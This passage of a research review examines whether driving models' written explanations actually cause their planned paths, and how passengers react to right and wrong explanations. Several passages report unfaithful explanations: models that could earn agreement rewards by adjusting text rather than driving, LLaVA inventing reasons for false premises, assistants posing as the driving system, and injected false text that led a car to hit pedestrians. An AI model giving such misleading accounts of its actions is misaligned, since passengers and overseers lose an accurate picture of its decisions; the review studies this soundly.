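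Nguyen and colleagues' 0.39-metre figure measures the effect on a single plan, but small effects can add up over a drive. When they inserted reasoning such as "there is a car ahead" at every step of a closed-loop drive on an empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 had covered 20.1 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. Each slightly shorter plan slows the car, and the lower speed then enters the ego history, which strongly influences the next plan. Text that has little effect in an open-loop test can therefore have a large effect on the road if the model keeps writing it.

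The text's effect also depends on what the cameras show. Nguyen and colleagues told Alpamayo 1.5 at every step that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. The car then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Without the false text, it had always stopped. When a stopped car filled the lane, the text had no effect. The pedestrian waiting at our crossing is closer to the first case, where a wrong sentence is most dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues point out the dilemma that if the text really controls the car, errors in the text will also affect its driving.

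The results for ORION are easier to reconcile. Nguyen and colleagues took a piece of its reasoning that had preceded braking and inserted it throughout a drive, which shortened the three-second plan by 0.437 metres on average. Randomly shuffling the words shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" over and over shortened it by 0.846 metres. Like Manalu and colleagues, they found that the text affects ORION in a way that has little to do with its meaning. Yet ORION's stated and actual changes of speed agreed more consistently than Alpamayo's in many scenarios.

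Both studies found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds more strongly to meaning than Alpamayo-R1 does, and both link this to the newer model's reinforcement learning. This is plausible because that training was meant to align text and path. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer backbone and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenarios to which they added noise, fog or lighting changes. When the written reasoning changed, the path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres, combined across its 64 positions, compared with 4.1 metres when the reasoning stayed the same. These figures correspond to typical shifts of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres at each position. The difference is useful for a warning system, but it doesn't show that the text moved the path, since heavy noise can disturb both. The researchers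 also suppressed the reasoning by limiting the model to one token of output, and found that the reasoning was associated with an 11.8% lower trajectory error on average. They concede that this isn't a clean test of the reasoning's content.

### Simulated hazards and few models

All the hazards in Cercola and colleagues' study are simulated, because human drivers usually avoid situations where a moving car must brake for a stationary obstacle, and real recordings contain very few of them. The collision rates therefore don't measure how often a real car would crash. Alpamayo was trained on real recordings, so it may rely less on its cameras when it sees CARLA's simulated images. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues treat the effects of text they measured as upper limits. Unfamiliar images could also have made the braking worse in Cercola and colleagues' study, although the failure also occurred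 in scenes reconstructed from real drives.

Cercola and colleagues ran the full series of tests only on Alpamayo 1.5, but made shorter checks on two other models. Senna, which outputs driving decisions in words, output a decision to brake or stop in 12% of cases both with and without an obstacle, even though its output often mentioned the stopped vehicle. VaVAM, which plans from video without language or an explicit record of its speed, collided as often as Alpamayo 1.5 in closed-loop tests, so removing the ego history wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

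Manalu and colleagues could test only models whose text they could edit before the model computed its path, so they excluded OmniDrive, AutoDrive-R² and a third model. How the larger Alpamayo 2 Super would respond to such edits is still unknown.

### Training a stronger link

Several teams have tried to train models whose path follows the text more closely. *WorkDrive* (2026), a model for driving through roadworks, receives a reward during reinforcement learning when its stated manoeuvre matches the direction its path curves. *STEER* (2026) rewards agreement between the decision in the reasoning and the generated path. Both rewards have the same weakness as NVIDIA's agreement reward, because the model may earn them by adjusting its text instead of its path.

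*CausalDriveBench* compared four driving models with the general-purpose models they were built on. Performance on questions about causes fell most with rewards that tied the reasoning to familiar trajectories, and least with rewards for correct answers. *CausalDriveBench* attributes the difference to the rewards, but four pairs of models are too few to rule out other explanations.

Foutter and colleagues reward agreement at more points. Their critic model, Pinocchio, checks whether the scene description fits the images, whether it supports the justification, whether the justification supports the decision, and whether the path fits both. On recordings from Germany, 61.4% of the outputs of the model trained with Pinocchio were consistent, compared with 57.5% when a general vision-language model compared the reasoning with an expert's and 43.4% when the reward depended only on trajectory error.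 The model trained with Pinocchio had an average displacement error of 4.32 metres, slightly worse than the 4.17 metres of the model trained only on trajectory error. Google's Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded the final outputs, so part of the improvement in consistency may reflect Gemini's biases.

The team then used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Its model responded appropriately in both text and path in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5.

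*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training reasons from a rule-based planner that does the driving, rather than from onlookers' guesses. A program turns the planner's record of active constraints, safety checks and scores into the reasoning that the model learns to write. As in DriveLM's simulated data, these reasons are true of the rule-based planner, but whether the trained network uses them when it plans still needs testing.

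*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) shows the clearest improvement so far. Its model chooses one of four speed decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target value, such as the stopping distance. A lookup table converts the choice into a code for the planner. Recorded drives contain only one decision per scene, so a planner can learn to ignore the code and predict the path from the images. To prevent this, the team generated an alternative path for each remaining decision that was safe and legal in the scene, and trained the planner to produce the path that matched the code.

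When the team forced a different decision on the trained model, the path followed it in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. In closed-loop driving, the stated decision contradicted the planned path in 1.8% of frames (measured on a subset of ten routes), compared with 83.5% for MindDrive. Removing the alternative paths from training raised the rate of contradictions from 2% to 25%, a larger increase than removing any other component caused. The model also successfully completed more test routes than MindDrive on the same hardware, 55.91% compared with 46.59%.

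The car's actual motion still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to constant replanning. A passenger who reads "slow down" could often feel the car do something else. The training also ties the path to the decision but not to the reason for it. "Slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the van" produce the same code if the target speed is the same, so a path that matches the decision doesn't show which was the reason.

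## Controlled studies of passengers who receive explanations

A passenger at the crossing has only the view through the windscreen, the feel of the brakes and a sentence on a screen or from a loudspeaker, and can't remove the pedestrian and rerun the planner to test the explanation. Several teams have measured how such explanations affect people, often by changing the explanation while the car drives in the same way. They mostly asked people to rate how they felt.

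### Trust and warranted reliance

Studies of explanations measure several different outcomes, and the word "trust" often covers all of them. At the crossing, researchers could measure them like this:

| Outcome | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Comfort | The passenger rates how they felt while the car braked |
| Trust | The passenger rates how sure they are that the car will handle crossings safely |
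| Understanding | The passenger names the cause of the braking, and the researcher checks it with an intervention on the planner |
| Prediction | The researcher pauses the ride and asks what the car will do next, or would do without the pedestrian |
| Warranted reliance | The researcher includes rides in which the car fails, and records whether the passenger relies on it only in the others |

In their survey, Omeiza and colleagues use a common definition of trust in automation: the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. People can trust a system too much and use it for things it can't do, or trust it too little and use it less than they could.

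In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue, like Kuznietsov and colleagues, that explanations should match passengers' trust to what the car can actually do, not simply increase it. This matters even for passengers who will never take the wheel, because a driverless car is designed for certain areas and conditions. Someone who believes it can drive anywhere may rely on it in weather it can't handle.

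Suppose a car would drive safely in 90 of 100 situations and fail in the other ten. A passenger decides each time whether to rely on it:

| Explanations | Relies when the car drives safely | Relies when the car fails | Overall reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| A reassuring sentence for every action | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Sentences that reveal what the car has missed | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 83% |

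Passengers rely on the car most when they receive the reassuring sentences, but they are no better than before at telling safe situations from dangerous ones. These sentences would rank first in a study that measured only overall reliance.

Trust can also rise when an explanation contains no real information. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, cite earlier research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. Some studies don't measure a change in trust. In *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 participants believed they would trust a self-driving car significantly more if it could explain its actions. They were predicting their own attitude, and they might say the same about a false explanation they believed.

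### Right and wrong explanations of identical driving

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of wrong explanations by keeping the driving identical. The 232 participants lived across the United States and averaged 23.6 years old, and many were undergraduates. They watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, with situations such as roadworks, erratic drivers and pedestrians in the road. The car always drove correctly and lawfully, because the team dropped three of the original 27 scenarios in which the driving was imperfect.

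The explanations, modelled on those of the 2018 BDD-X study, appeared on the dashboard and were also audible. Each participant watched nine scenarios three times, once with each kind of explanation. For a car braking for a pedestrian, these were:

- **Accurate:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- **Wrong action and reason:** "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

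After each video, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car or take control:

| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Choice to rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

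All these differences were statistically significant. The drop in confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving never changed. Participants apparently took the explanation as evidence of how well the car could drive.

That inference is sensible if the explanation comes from the driving system. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may indicate poor perception, and announcing a merge may mean the car is about to merge. Participants also seemed to consider what would happen if the car took the announced action. Their confidence was 0.45 points lower when that action would have caused a crash than when it would have been harmless. But if a separate model writes the text, its errors may be unrelated to the planner, and a passenger cannot tell which system is at fault.

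Wrong explanations made people less willing to rely on the car, even though it drove well in every video and relying on it would have been justified. The experiment didn't include a dangerous car, so it can't show whether good explanations help people notice one. It also had no videos without explanations, so we can't tell whether accurate explanations made people more comfortable than no explanation would have.

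The design may have exaggerated the effect of errors. Participants watched the same drive three times with different text, which drew attention to the text, and two thirds of the explanations were wrong. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition may have affected the ratings. After seeing these errors, participants trusted self-driving cars in general much the same as before. The only change was that they felt they had a poorer understanding of why such cars make their decisions.

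Kaufman and colleagues suggest that developers who can improve only one thing should make sure the car describes its action correctly, but their main results don't really support this. Getting the reason wrong lowered comfort by 1.11 points, and getting the action wrong as well lowered it by another 0.77. For satisfaction, the drops were 3.25 and 0.93. A wrong action might have mattered more by itself, but the team didn't test one with a correct reason because they considered that combination implausible.

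### Errors that nobody notices

Participants in this experiment could see the pedestrian and the car's movement, so they could recognise the errors. Kaufman and colleagues regard this as an advantage of studying driving, since people need specialist knowledge to catch a wrong explanation of a medical scan. They also cite a study of another AI system in which non-experts tended to miss errors in the explanations and believe the system.

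The ratings therefore show how people respond to errors they can detect. An unnoticed error has no obvious way to make them less comfortable, and a false reason that sounds good might make them more comfortable.

The researchers wrote the "accurate" explanations to match the videos and did not compare them with a planner's internal workings. An unfaithful explanation that fitted the video would also have counted as accurate, and participants would presumably have rated it the same. The difference between 4.59 and 3.48 is therefore evidence that plausible explanations make people more comfortable than implausible ones, whether or not the plausible ones are faithful.

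### Vague and detailed explanations

A developer could avoid visible errors by making explanations vaguer. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three rides of about four minutes, in varying order, while a voice announced nearby objects and gave reasons for the car's actions. The car obeyed traffic rules and avoided collisions throughout.

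On one ride, the spoken explanations were deliberately vague, calling bicycles, motorbikes and cars "vehicles" and a traffic light a "traffic sign" without giving its colour. The other two rides had detailed explanations. On one of them, 1 of the 22 explanations contained an error, such as calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong, with errors such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist or saying that a green light was switched off.

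Participants answered questions on a seven-point scale after each ride. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe:

| Measure | Vague | Detailed, 5% wrong | Detailed, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Desire to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

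The team expected people to feel safer when vague wording hid the errors, but the first two safety scores are nearly the same. The abstract of the preprint, *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), still claimed that detailed explanations with few errors made people feel safer than vague ones. The published version claims only that vagueness didn't help.

In the simulator study, one error in 22 explanations did no measurable harm, whereas one wrong reason clearly lowered the ratings in Kaufman and colleagues' study. Kaufman's participants rated each short video immediately after its explanation. The simulator participants rated a whole ride, so they could easily overlook or forgive one explanation that called a car a van. Passengers may therefore tolerate occasional small mistakes, although neither study tested how many.

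Vague wording also removes information that could help passengers judge the car. A car that recognises everything and a car that confuses cyclists with pedestrians can both announce "vehicle ahead". Concealing errors did no harm in this experiment because they never affected the driving, but the same wording would conceal errors that did.

Anxiety isn't necessarily a bad outcome either. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt they had to watch the car because its explanations were so often wrong. If a real car misidentified half of what it announced, watching it would be reasonable. Omeiza and colleagues add that information about small errors can help engineers and remote operators, even if it only worries a passenger.

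According to *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when in-car assistants should talk, telling people how uncertain a system is can help them judge its capabilities. At the crossing, "someone may be about to cross" might work better than "road user ahead" or a confident but wrong statement.

### Messages for people who still have to drive

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) studied drivers rather than passengers. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. They steered, but the car braked automatically when an obstacle or pedestrian suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard what it was about to do ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

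Drivers who heard only what the car was doing went over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing.

Of the six measures of safe driving, only this one differed significantly between the groups, which had about 16 people each. With so many measures and so few people, the result could be partly luck. Drivers who heard a reason rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable, with a combined score of 24.32 compared with 21.35.

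The study is best known for finding that the combined message was the safest but also the least pleasant. The second finding is less certain because the paper defines higher scores on its emotion scale as more positive but treats the highest score, 15.57 for the combined message, as the most negative. If the definition is right, drivers liked the combined message best.

In Wang's simulator study of 39 drivers, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, people preferred more information, but it may have slowed their reactions to hazards. In Koo and colleagues' study, by contrast, drivers who received the longest message drove most safely. The two studies measured different things, and a driver can keep to the road but still react late to a hazard. In both studies, drivers' preferences were a poor guide to which message was safest.

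These studies are relevant to safety drivers but much less relevant to passengers. Unlike a passenger, a driver may have to process a message while steering, and a badly worded one can make them drift off the road. Koo and colleagues also gave only correct warnings about obstacles, so their results don't show how drivers react when the reason is false.

### When passengers want an explanation

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, showed 18 people 38 short driving videos without explanations and asked how necessary an explanation would be for each. The average rating per video ranged from 2.27 to 8.22 out of 10. People agreed most about a video with sudden braking and least about one in which the car gradually sped up.

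The type of situation predicted these ratings poorly. Near-crashes had the strongest correlation with the need for an explanation, but it was only 0.18, or about 3% of the variation. For videos with pedestrians, the correlation was 0.02. A passenger at our crossing might therefore want an explanation if the car brakes hard, but not if it slows as expected.

Shen and colleagues also concluded that explanations increase trust, but their evidence is weak. They asked participants where they would sit in a self-driving car with and without explanations. Of those who chose a different seat when the car had explanations, 83.3% made a change that the team interpreted as a sign of relief. With 18 participants, 83.3% could be as few as five people out of six. None of the participants had experienced a ride with explanations, and Shen and colleagues note that people may move to the back because they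 feel relaxed or because they think it is safer.

The team then trained a model to detect from camera images when an explanation was needed. Its best score was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.54 for random guessing. In *TimelyTale*, Kim and colleagues recorded passengers' requests for explanations on real roads. Driving data and passengers' physiological signals were especially useful for predicting these requests. This may be because passengers want an explanation when the car's movement startles them, and a camera pointed at the road can't detect that reaction.

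Several studies have found that explanations work best when given before the car acts. In DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan reports that explanations increased trust only when people received them before the action, and says that explanations afterwards "don't seem to do much".

Hint-AD and driving VLAs could explain the braking in advance, but a separate model with only the camera video would have to predict what the car will do. An early explanation can still be false, and people may find it more convincing simply because the car then does what they were told it would do.

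### Videos, simulators and real roads

Watching a video is a poor substitute for riding in a car. Kaufman and colleagues used videos partly because testing wrong explanations on real roads could endanger participants, and they warn that people's stated willingness to rely on a car may not match what they would do if they could be hurt. A simulator can include a seat, a steering wheel and a view in every direction, but people still know they are safe, and the movement feels different from a real car's.

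In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) took passengers out in real vehicles and used mixed reality to add visual explanations to their view. The display showed what the car perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both, either continuously or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and their own awareness of the situation without adding to their mental effort, even though the display gave no reasons for the car's actions.

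This finding supports displaying what the car detects, with outlines like the boxes in 3D dense captioning. It also shows how passengers can trust the car more without better understanding its decisions. If the display outlines both the van and the pedestrian at the crossing, a passenger can feel reassured without learning which of them, if either, made the car brake.

This study used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person drives while passengers have the impression of riding in an automated car. *TimelyTale*, by Kim and colleagues, used the same method and cites a comparison that found no significant difference in passengers' perceptions and behaviour between a hidden driver and real automation. The method is therefore reasonable for studying how a ride feels, but it can't test whether explanations are faithful to a planner, because a person makes the driving decisions.

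Some results conflict across settings. Drivers in Koo and colleagues' simulator rated the car more highly when they heard reasons, but passengers on the road trusted it more even without them. The drivers heard a short warning just before an emergency, while the passengers could look at a display of the surroundings during an ordinary ride. The display may have let the passengers work out the reasons themselves, correctly or not.

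The findings also conflict on whether more information is a burden. Koo and colleagues thought drivers disliked the combined message and blamed overload, but in the on-road study, the display of the car's perception added no mental effort. Passengers in the on-road study didn't have to drive, and they could ignore a display more easily than a voice. Passengers may still be overloaded, and Kim, Yeo and colleagues suggest using the estimated traffic risk to decide when to show explanations to people who feel overwhelmed.

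Risk also affects reliance. In Kaufman and colleagues' video study, participants were less comfortable relying on the car in situations they considered more harmful, regardless of the explanation. But they were more willing to rely on it in situations they considered difficult to drive, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. An explanation that works on a quiet street may therefore have a different effect in an emergency.

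Most of these samples were small, and several were largely students. *When2Talk* lists cultural background among the factors that have changed people's opinions of explanations, so the exact scores may not apply in other cultures. Effect sizes are also hard to compare because the studies used different scales and questioned participants at different moments.

### Explanations from language models

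In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) followed up on Atakishiyev's earlier suggestion to ask models misleading questions. For each of five driving scenes, they asked LLaVA one normal question and one with a false premise, such as why the car was turning right when it was going straight. LLaVA accepted the false premises and invented reasons to fit them.

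Twenty people then judged the answers, giving 100 judgements for each kind of question. They rejected LLaVA's false answers in 97 cases and were unsure in the other three. They accepted its answers to the normal questions in only 78 cases. Afterwards, 17 of the 20 said incorrect answers would affect how safe they felt.

People were very good at catching these errors, but the task made it easy. Participants received a label with the car's true action, so any answer about a right turn had to be wrong if the car was going straight. The normal questions were closer to what a passenger would face, and people were much less sure about those answers. The experiment didn't test a false reason for the correct action, such as "slowing for the pedestrian" when the planner was responding to the van.

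Newer systems could produce many more explanations of this kind. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) combines a driving network trained by reinforcement learning with language models that decide when passengers need an explanation and write "safety-oriented justifications". A language model asked for such justifications can probably make almost any action sound careful, and passengers might give it higher ratings for doing so, as with the invented red lights in Gomes and colleagues' rain example.

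*The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (Hardin, 2026) describes a similar problem with in-car assistants, many of which speak as if they were the car although a separate system does the driving. Hardin notes that nobody has studied how passengers react when they learn this, and warns that some may feel betrayed. In one experiment Hardin cites, using separate voice assistants for driving and entertainment made no significant difference to people's trust. Splitting the assistant in two may therefore not be enough to make passengers question what they are told about the driving.

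He proposes an experiment with assistants that are unconnected, partly connected or fully connected to the driving system. Only some passengers would learn about the connection during the ride, and the researchers would compare passengers' trust and sense of risk. This would show whether people care where an explanation comes from, but not whether they can recognise a false one.

For such a study, researchers would need two planners that drive the same way on ordinary rides. Suppose both cars slow at a crossing, and passengers in both hear "slowing for the pedestrian". Suppose also that deletion tests have already shown that the first planner responds to the pedestrian, while the second only continues the car's earlier braking. Up to this point, both groups of passengers see, hear and feel the same things, so their comfort and trust should be the same too.

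The researchers could then show each group a new situation in which a pedestrian steps out while their car is travelling at a steady speed. If people in both groups predict that the car will brake, the explanation has misled those with the second planner. Ratings of comfort or trust would not have revealed this mistake. For the test to work, researchers must be able to check the explanations against the planner's internal workings, as they can with CW-Net, which its developers studied both online and on the road.

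## A road test of explanations tied to the planner's own concepts

CW-Net, short for Concept-Wrapper Network, gives a value to each phrase on a fixed list, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", instead of writing sentences. The planner uses those same values to choose its trajectory. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, introduced the method in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published a revised version in September 2026.

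In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer who worked on CW-Net, calls these explanations "causally faithful". He contrasts them with natural-language explanations, which people can understand but which may be inaccurate. If he is right, CW-Net's reasons are causally linked to the path it plans. Researchers who edited the text of driving VLAs often found that link weak or missing.

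### Scoring paths through named concepts

The planner in these tests builds on DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues drove on the Las Vegas Strip (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). A hand-written generator proposes many paths along the route, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to moderate acceleration at 1.5 m/s², and a safety filter removes those that could end in a collision. A neural network then gives each remaining path τ a score r(τ), and the planner picks the path with the highest score. The CW-Net work used 146 candidate paths.

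The network learned to score from more than 500 hours of expert driving. In training, the probability of choosing a path τ* is

P(τ*) = exp r(τ*) / Σ exp r(τ)

where the sum covers all the candidates. Training raises this probability for the path closest to the one the human driver took. An engineer can list every candidate with its score, but a score is a single number and gives no reason for itself.

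Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, describe the scoring in two steps. One part of the network combines the scene and a candidate path into a list of internal numbers, and a final part turns that list into the score. Kenny and colleagues replaced the final part. Their concept layer converts the internal numbers into values c₁, c₂, …, cₖ, one for each named concept, and a new last stage f computes the score from those values alone:

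r(τ) = f(c₁, c₂, …, cₖ)

Since f receives only the concept values, two candidates with identical values must get identical scores. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained the layer on 130 million labelled scenes and also trained it to mimic the original planner's choices.

Suppose the list had only two concepts and the score were a weighted sum, −4 times the pedestrian value minus the vehicle value. At the crossing, two of the candidates might come out like this:

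| Candidate | "Close to pedestrian" | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the speed | 0.9 | 0.6 | −4.2 |
| Brake gently | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1.7 |

Braking wins by 2.5 points, of which 2.4 come from the pedestrian value and 0.1 from the vehicle value. With only these two candidates, the formula gives braking a probability of 92%. If an engineer sets the pedestrian value to zero in both rows, braking still wins, but only by 0.1 points (−0.5 against −0.6), and its probability falls to 52%. Anyone with the weights can check this by arithmetic.

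Hint-AD's aligned explanations can't offer this, because its planner works the same way without them. Alpamayo's action expert can use the images instead of its reasoning trace. In CW-Net, once the candidates and their concept values are fixed, the scene can't otherwise influence the choice among them. This design almost guarantees that the method passes the test of editing the stated reason.

### Good driving from unreliable concepts

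The planner with the concept layer had driving scores within 1% of the original's. It also picked the same candidate path as the original in 94–95% of cases, while a random choice among the 146 candidates would match less than 1% of the time. But the concept values come from the modified planner, so they can't explain the original's choice when the two planners disagree. Some of those disagreements may be between nearly identical paths.

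The concept values were much less accurate as descriptions of the street. In the preprint, the layer's accuracy was 54%. It detected concepts in 77% of the scenes where they were present (its recall), but only 23% of its detections were correct (its precision). If all three figures described a single concept, that concept would be present in about 16% of scenes, and the layer would falsely detect it in about half of the others. A program that always answered "absent" would then be right 84% of the time.

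These figures are hard to reconcile with MIT AeroAstro's statement that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in many settings. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the validation results published with the *Nature* version also contain concept errors.

An explanation can be wrong about the street but still report the planner's state correctly. For example, the planner's internal numbers may represent a stopped vehicle where the road is empty, which the layer correctly reports as a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle". Accuracy is measured against labels for the scene, so this counts as a mistake, just as it does when the layer misreads the planner. The accuracy figures therefore don't separate the two kinds of error, and a safety driver looking at the display also has difficulty telling them apart.

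### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

The team tested CW-Net in a Motional vehicle on a private track, with a trained safety driver at the wheel. Tomov also mentions data from public roads around Las Vegas, but The Rundown reports that a person was driving when the team made the public-road recordings used in its online research.

In one episode, the car stopped near parked cars while using a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept layer runs in parallel with the original scoring network. The layer receives the planner's internal numbers, but the original network still chooses the path, so the car would have stopped in the same place with the layer switched off. The explanation may well have been correct, but it was an aligned explanation, and the argument that every score passes through the concepts doesn't apply to it.

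A case involving a traffic cone better illustrates what the method can do. The car repeatedly stopped near a cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display instead showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data.

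Passengers' explanations are never tested by an intervention like removing the cone, which shows that the driver was wrong. But it doesn't show that the planner represented a vehicle. Something else about that stretch of track may have caused the stop, and "approaching stopped vehicle" may have been the nearest phrase on the list. With a precision of 23%, high values without a vehicle are common. Setting that value to zero and scoring the candidates again would show whether it caused the stop, but not whether its name was right.

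In the third episode, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, so the safety driver thought the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more cautious after noticing this. Later analysis showed that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the team had not configured the experimental planner to receive cyclists as input. The planner had been choosing paths that would have led to a collision, and a rule-based backup had braked each time.

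This is the strongest case for CW-Net. The car's behaviour looked safe, and a passenger would have had good reason to trust it. A captioning model running on the camera video would have made matters worse by correctly describing the cyclist. The low value was still only a clue, since the layer also misses about a quarter of the concepts that are present. Only the later analysis established what had happened.

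The name "close to cyclist" may also be misleading. If the planner had never received data about cyclists during training either, the layer could have learned to recognise them only from things that tend to accompany them, such as slow traffic, and a high value would have been a guess that a cyclist was near.

### Explaining the planner and explaining the car

"The car stopped because of the cyclist" was false of the planner and true of the car. The backup braked because the car had come too close to the cyclist, so an accident investigator who asked why the vehicle stopped would need that sentence. An engineer who asked whether the planner was safe around cyclists would need the low concept value. CW-Net could give only the engineer's answer, because it explains one step in a longer chain:

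| Part of the system | How it could make the car stop | Visible in the concept values? |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory generator | Proposes only paths that brake | No |
| Safety filter | Removes every path that keeps going | No |
| Scoring network | Gives a braking path the highest score | Yes |
| Systems after the planner | Shorten the chosen path or brake | No |

Tomov and colleagues write that most of the paths DriveIRL's generator proposes are unsuitable for most situations, and that sometimes all of them are. In that case, the scoring network picks the least bad one, and its concept values at best explain why that path scored better than the others. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth road episode after tracing its cause to the generator.

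The planner's trajectory goes to *Lab2Car*, a program that Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) built so that experimental planners could drive real cars safely. Lab2Car treats the trajectory as a rough sketch. It uses the sketch, the map and the predicted movements of other road users to set limits on where the car may be at each moment, then computes a new trajectory within those limits. The CW-Net road tests used Lab2Car, so the car didn't necessarily follow the trajectory that the concepts explained.

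The difference can be large. Heim and colleagues ran Lab2Car with a learned planner called Urban Driver in 1,602 simulated scenarios. Front collisions fell from 0.057 per scenario when Lab2Car only tracked the planner's path to 0.008 when it also had to avoid obstacles, and the average distance covered fell from 215 metres to 136. On a private track, Urban Driver chose a path that would have hit the vehicle ahead, and a rerun showed that the stricter setting would have prevented the collision. If the car had stopped under that setting, a faithful account of Urban Driver's reasons for driving on would not have explained the stop to a passenger.

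A car's explanations could include the missing steps if each part recorded when it intervened. This is fairly easy for a hand-written rule, which either fires or doesn't. In the cyclist episode, the safety driver would have learned more from a message such as "backup braking active" than from the concept display.

### What the display taught people

Most of the passenger studies measured comfort and trust, while Kenny and colleagues tested whether people came to understand the planner better. In the preprint's online study of 120 people, participants rated how far they agreed with a mistaken belief about the car's behaviour. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. This is a large improvement, but it depends on the team's own account of which belief was correct. For the cone and cyclist episodes, evidence from outside the display supports that account.

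The *Nature* version has different samples. The Rundown describes one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another with 99 people who passed attention checks. The second study compared the concepts with information about speed and steering, a tougher comparison than no information. The concepts improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, including in surprising events. None of this research measured whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

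The road episodes are weaker evidence about people. A safety driver is trained to distrust the car and take over, knows roughly how it works, and has good reason to watch a display. A passenger who reads "close to cyclist: 12%" might conclude that cyclists pose no danger, when in the third episode the opposite was true. Even the trained drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, according to the project page that The Rundown cites. The page also describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios and with one type of planner.

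### Information hidden in a concept's value

Researchers call a network that passes every prediction through named concepts a concept bottleneck model, and they have known for some years that the names can mislead. *Leakage* occurs when a concept's value carries information that the concept itself doesn't contain. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

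I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c is the correct yes-or-no label, ĉ is the value the network computes, and y is the final decision. H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. Leakage is therefore how much the computed value reduces our uncertainty about the decision when we already know the correct label.

Suppose the car is close to another vehicle in every scene of a test and should brake in half of them. The "close to vehicle" label is always "yes", so it gives no information about when to brake, and one bit of uncertainty remains. Now suppose the network gives "close to vehicle" a value of 0.91 whenever the car should brake and 0.89 whenever it shouldn't. The last stage can use that difference to decide correctly every time, so the leakage is one bit. A safety driver would see about 90% in both cases and couldn't tell that the decision depended on a small difference in the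 value that had nothing to do with how close the vehicle was.

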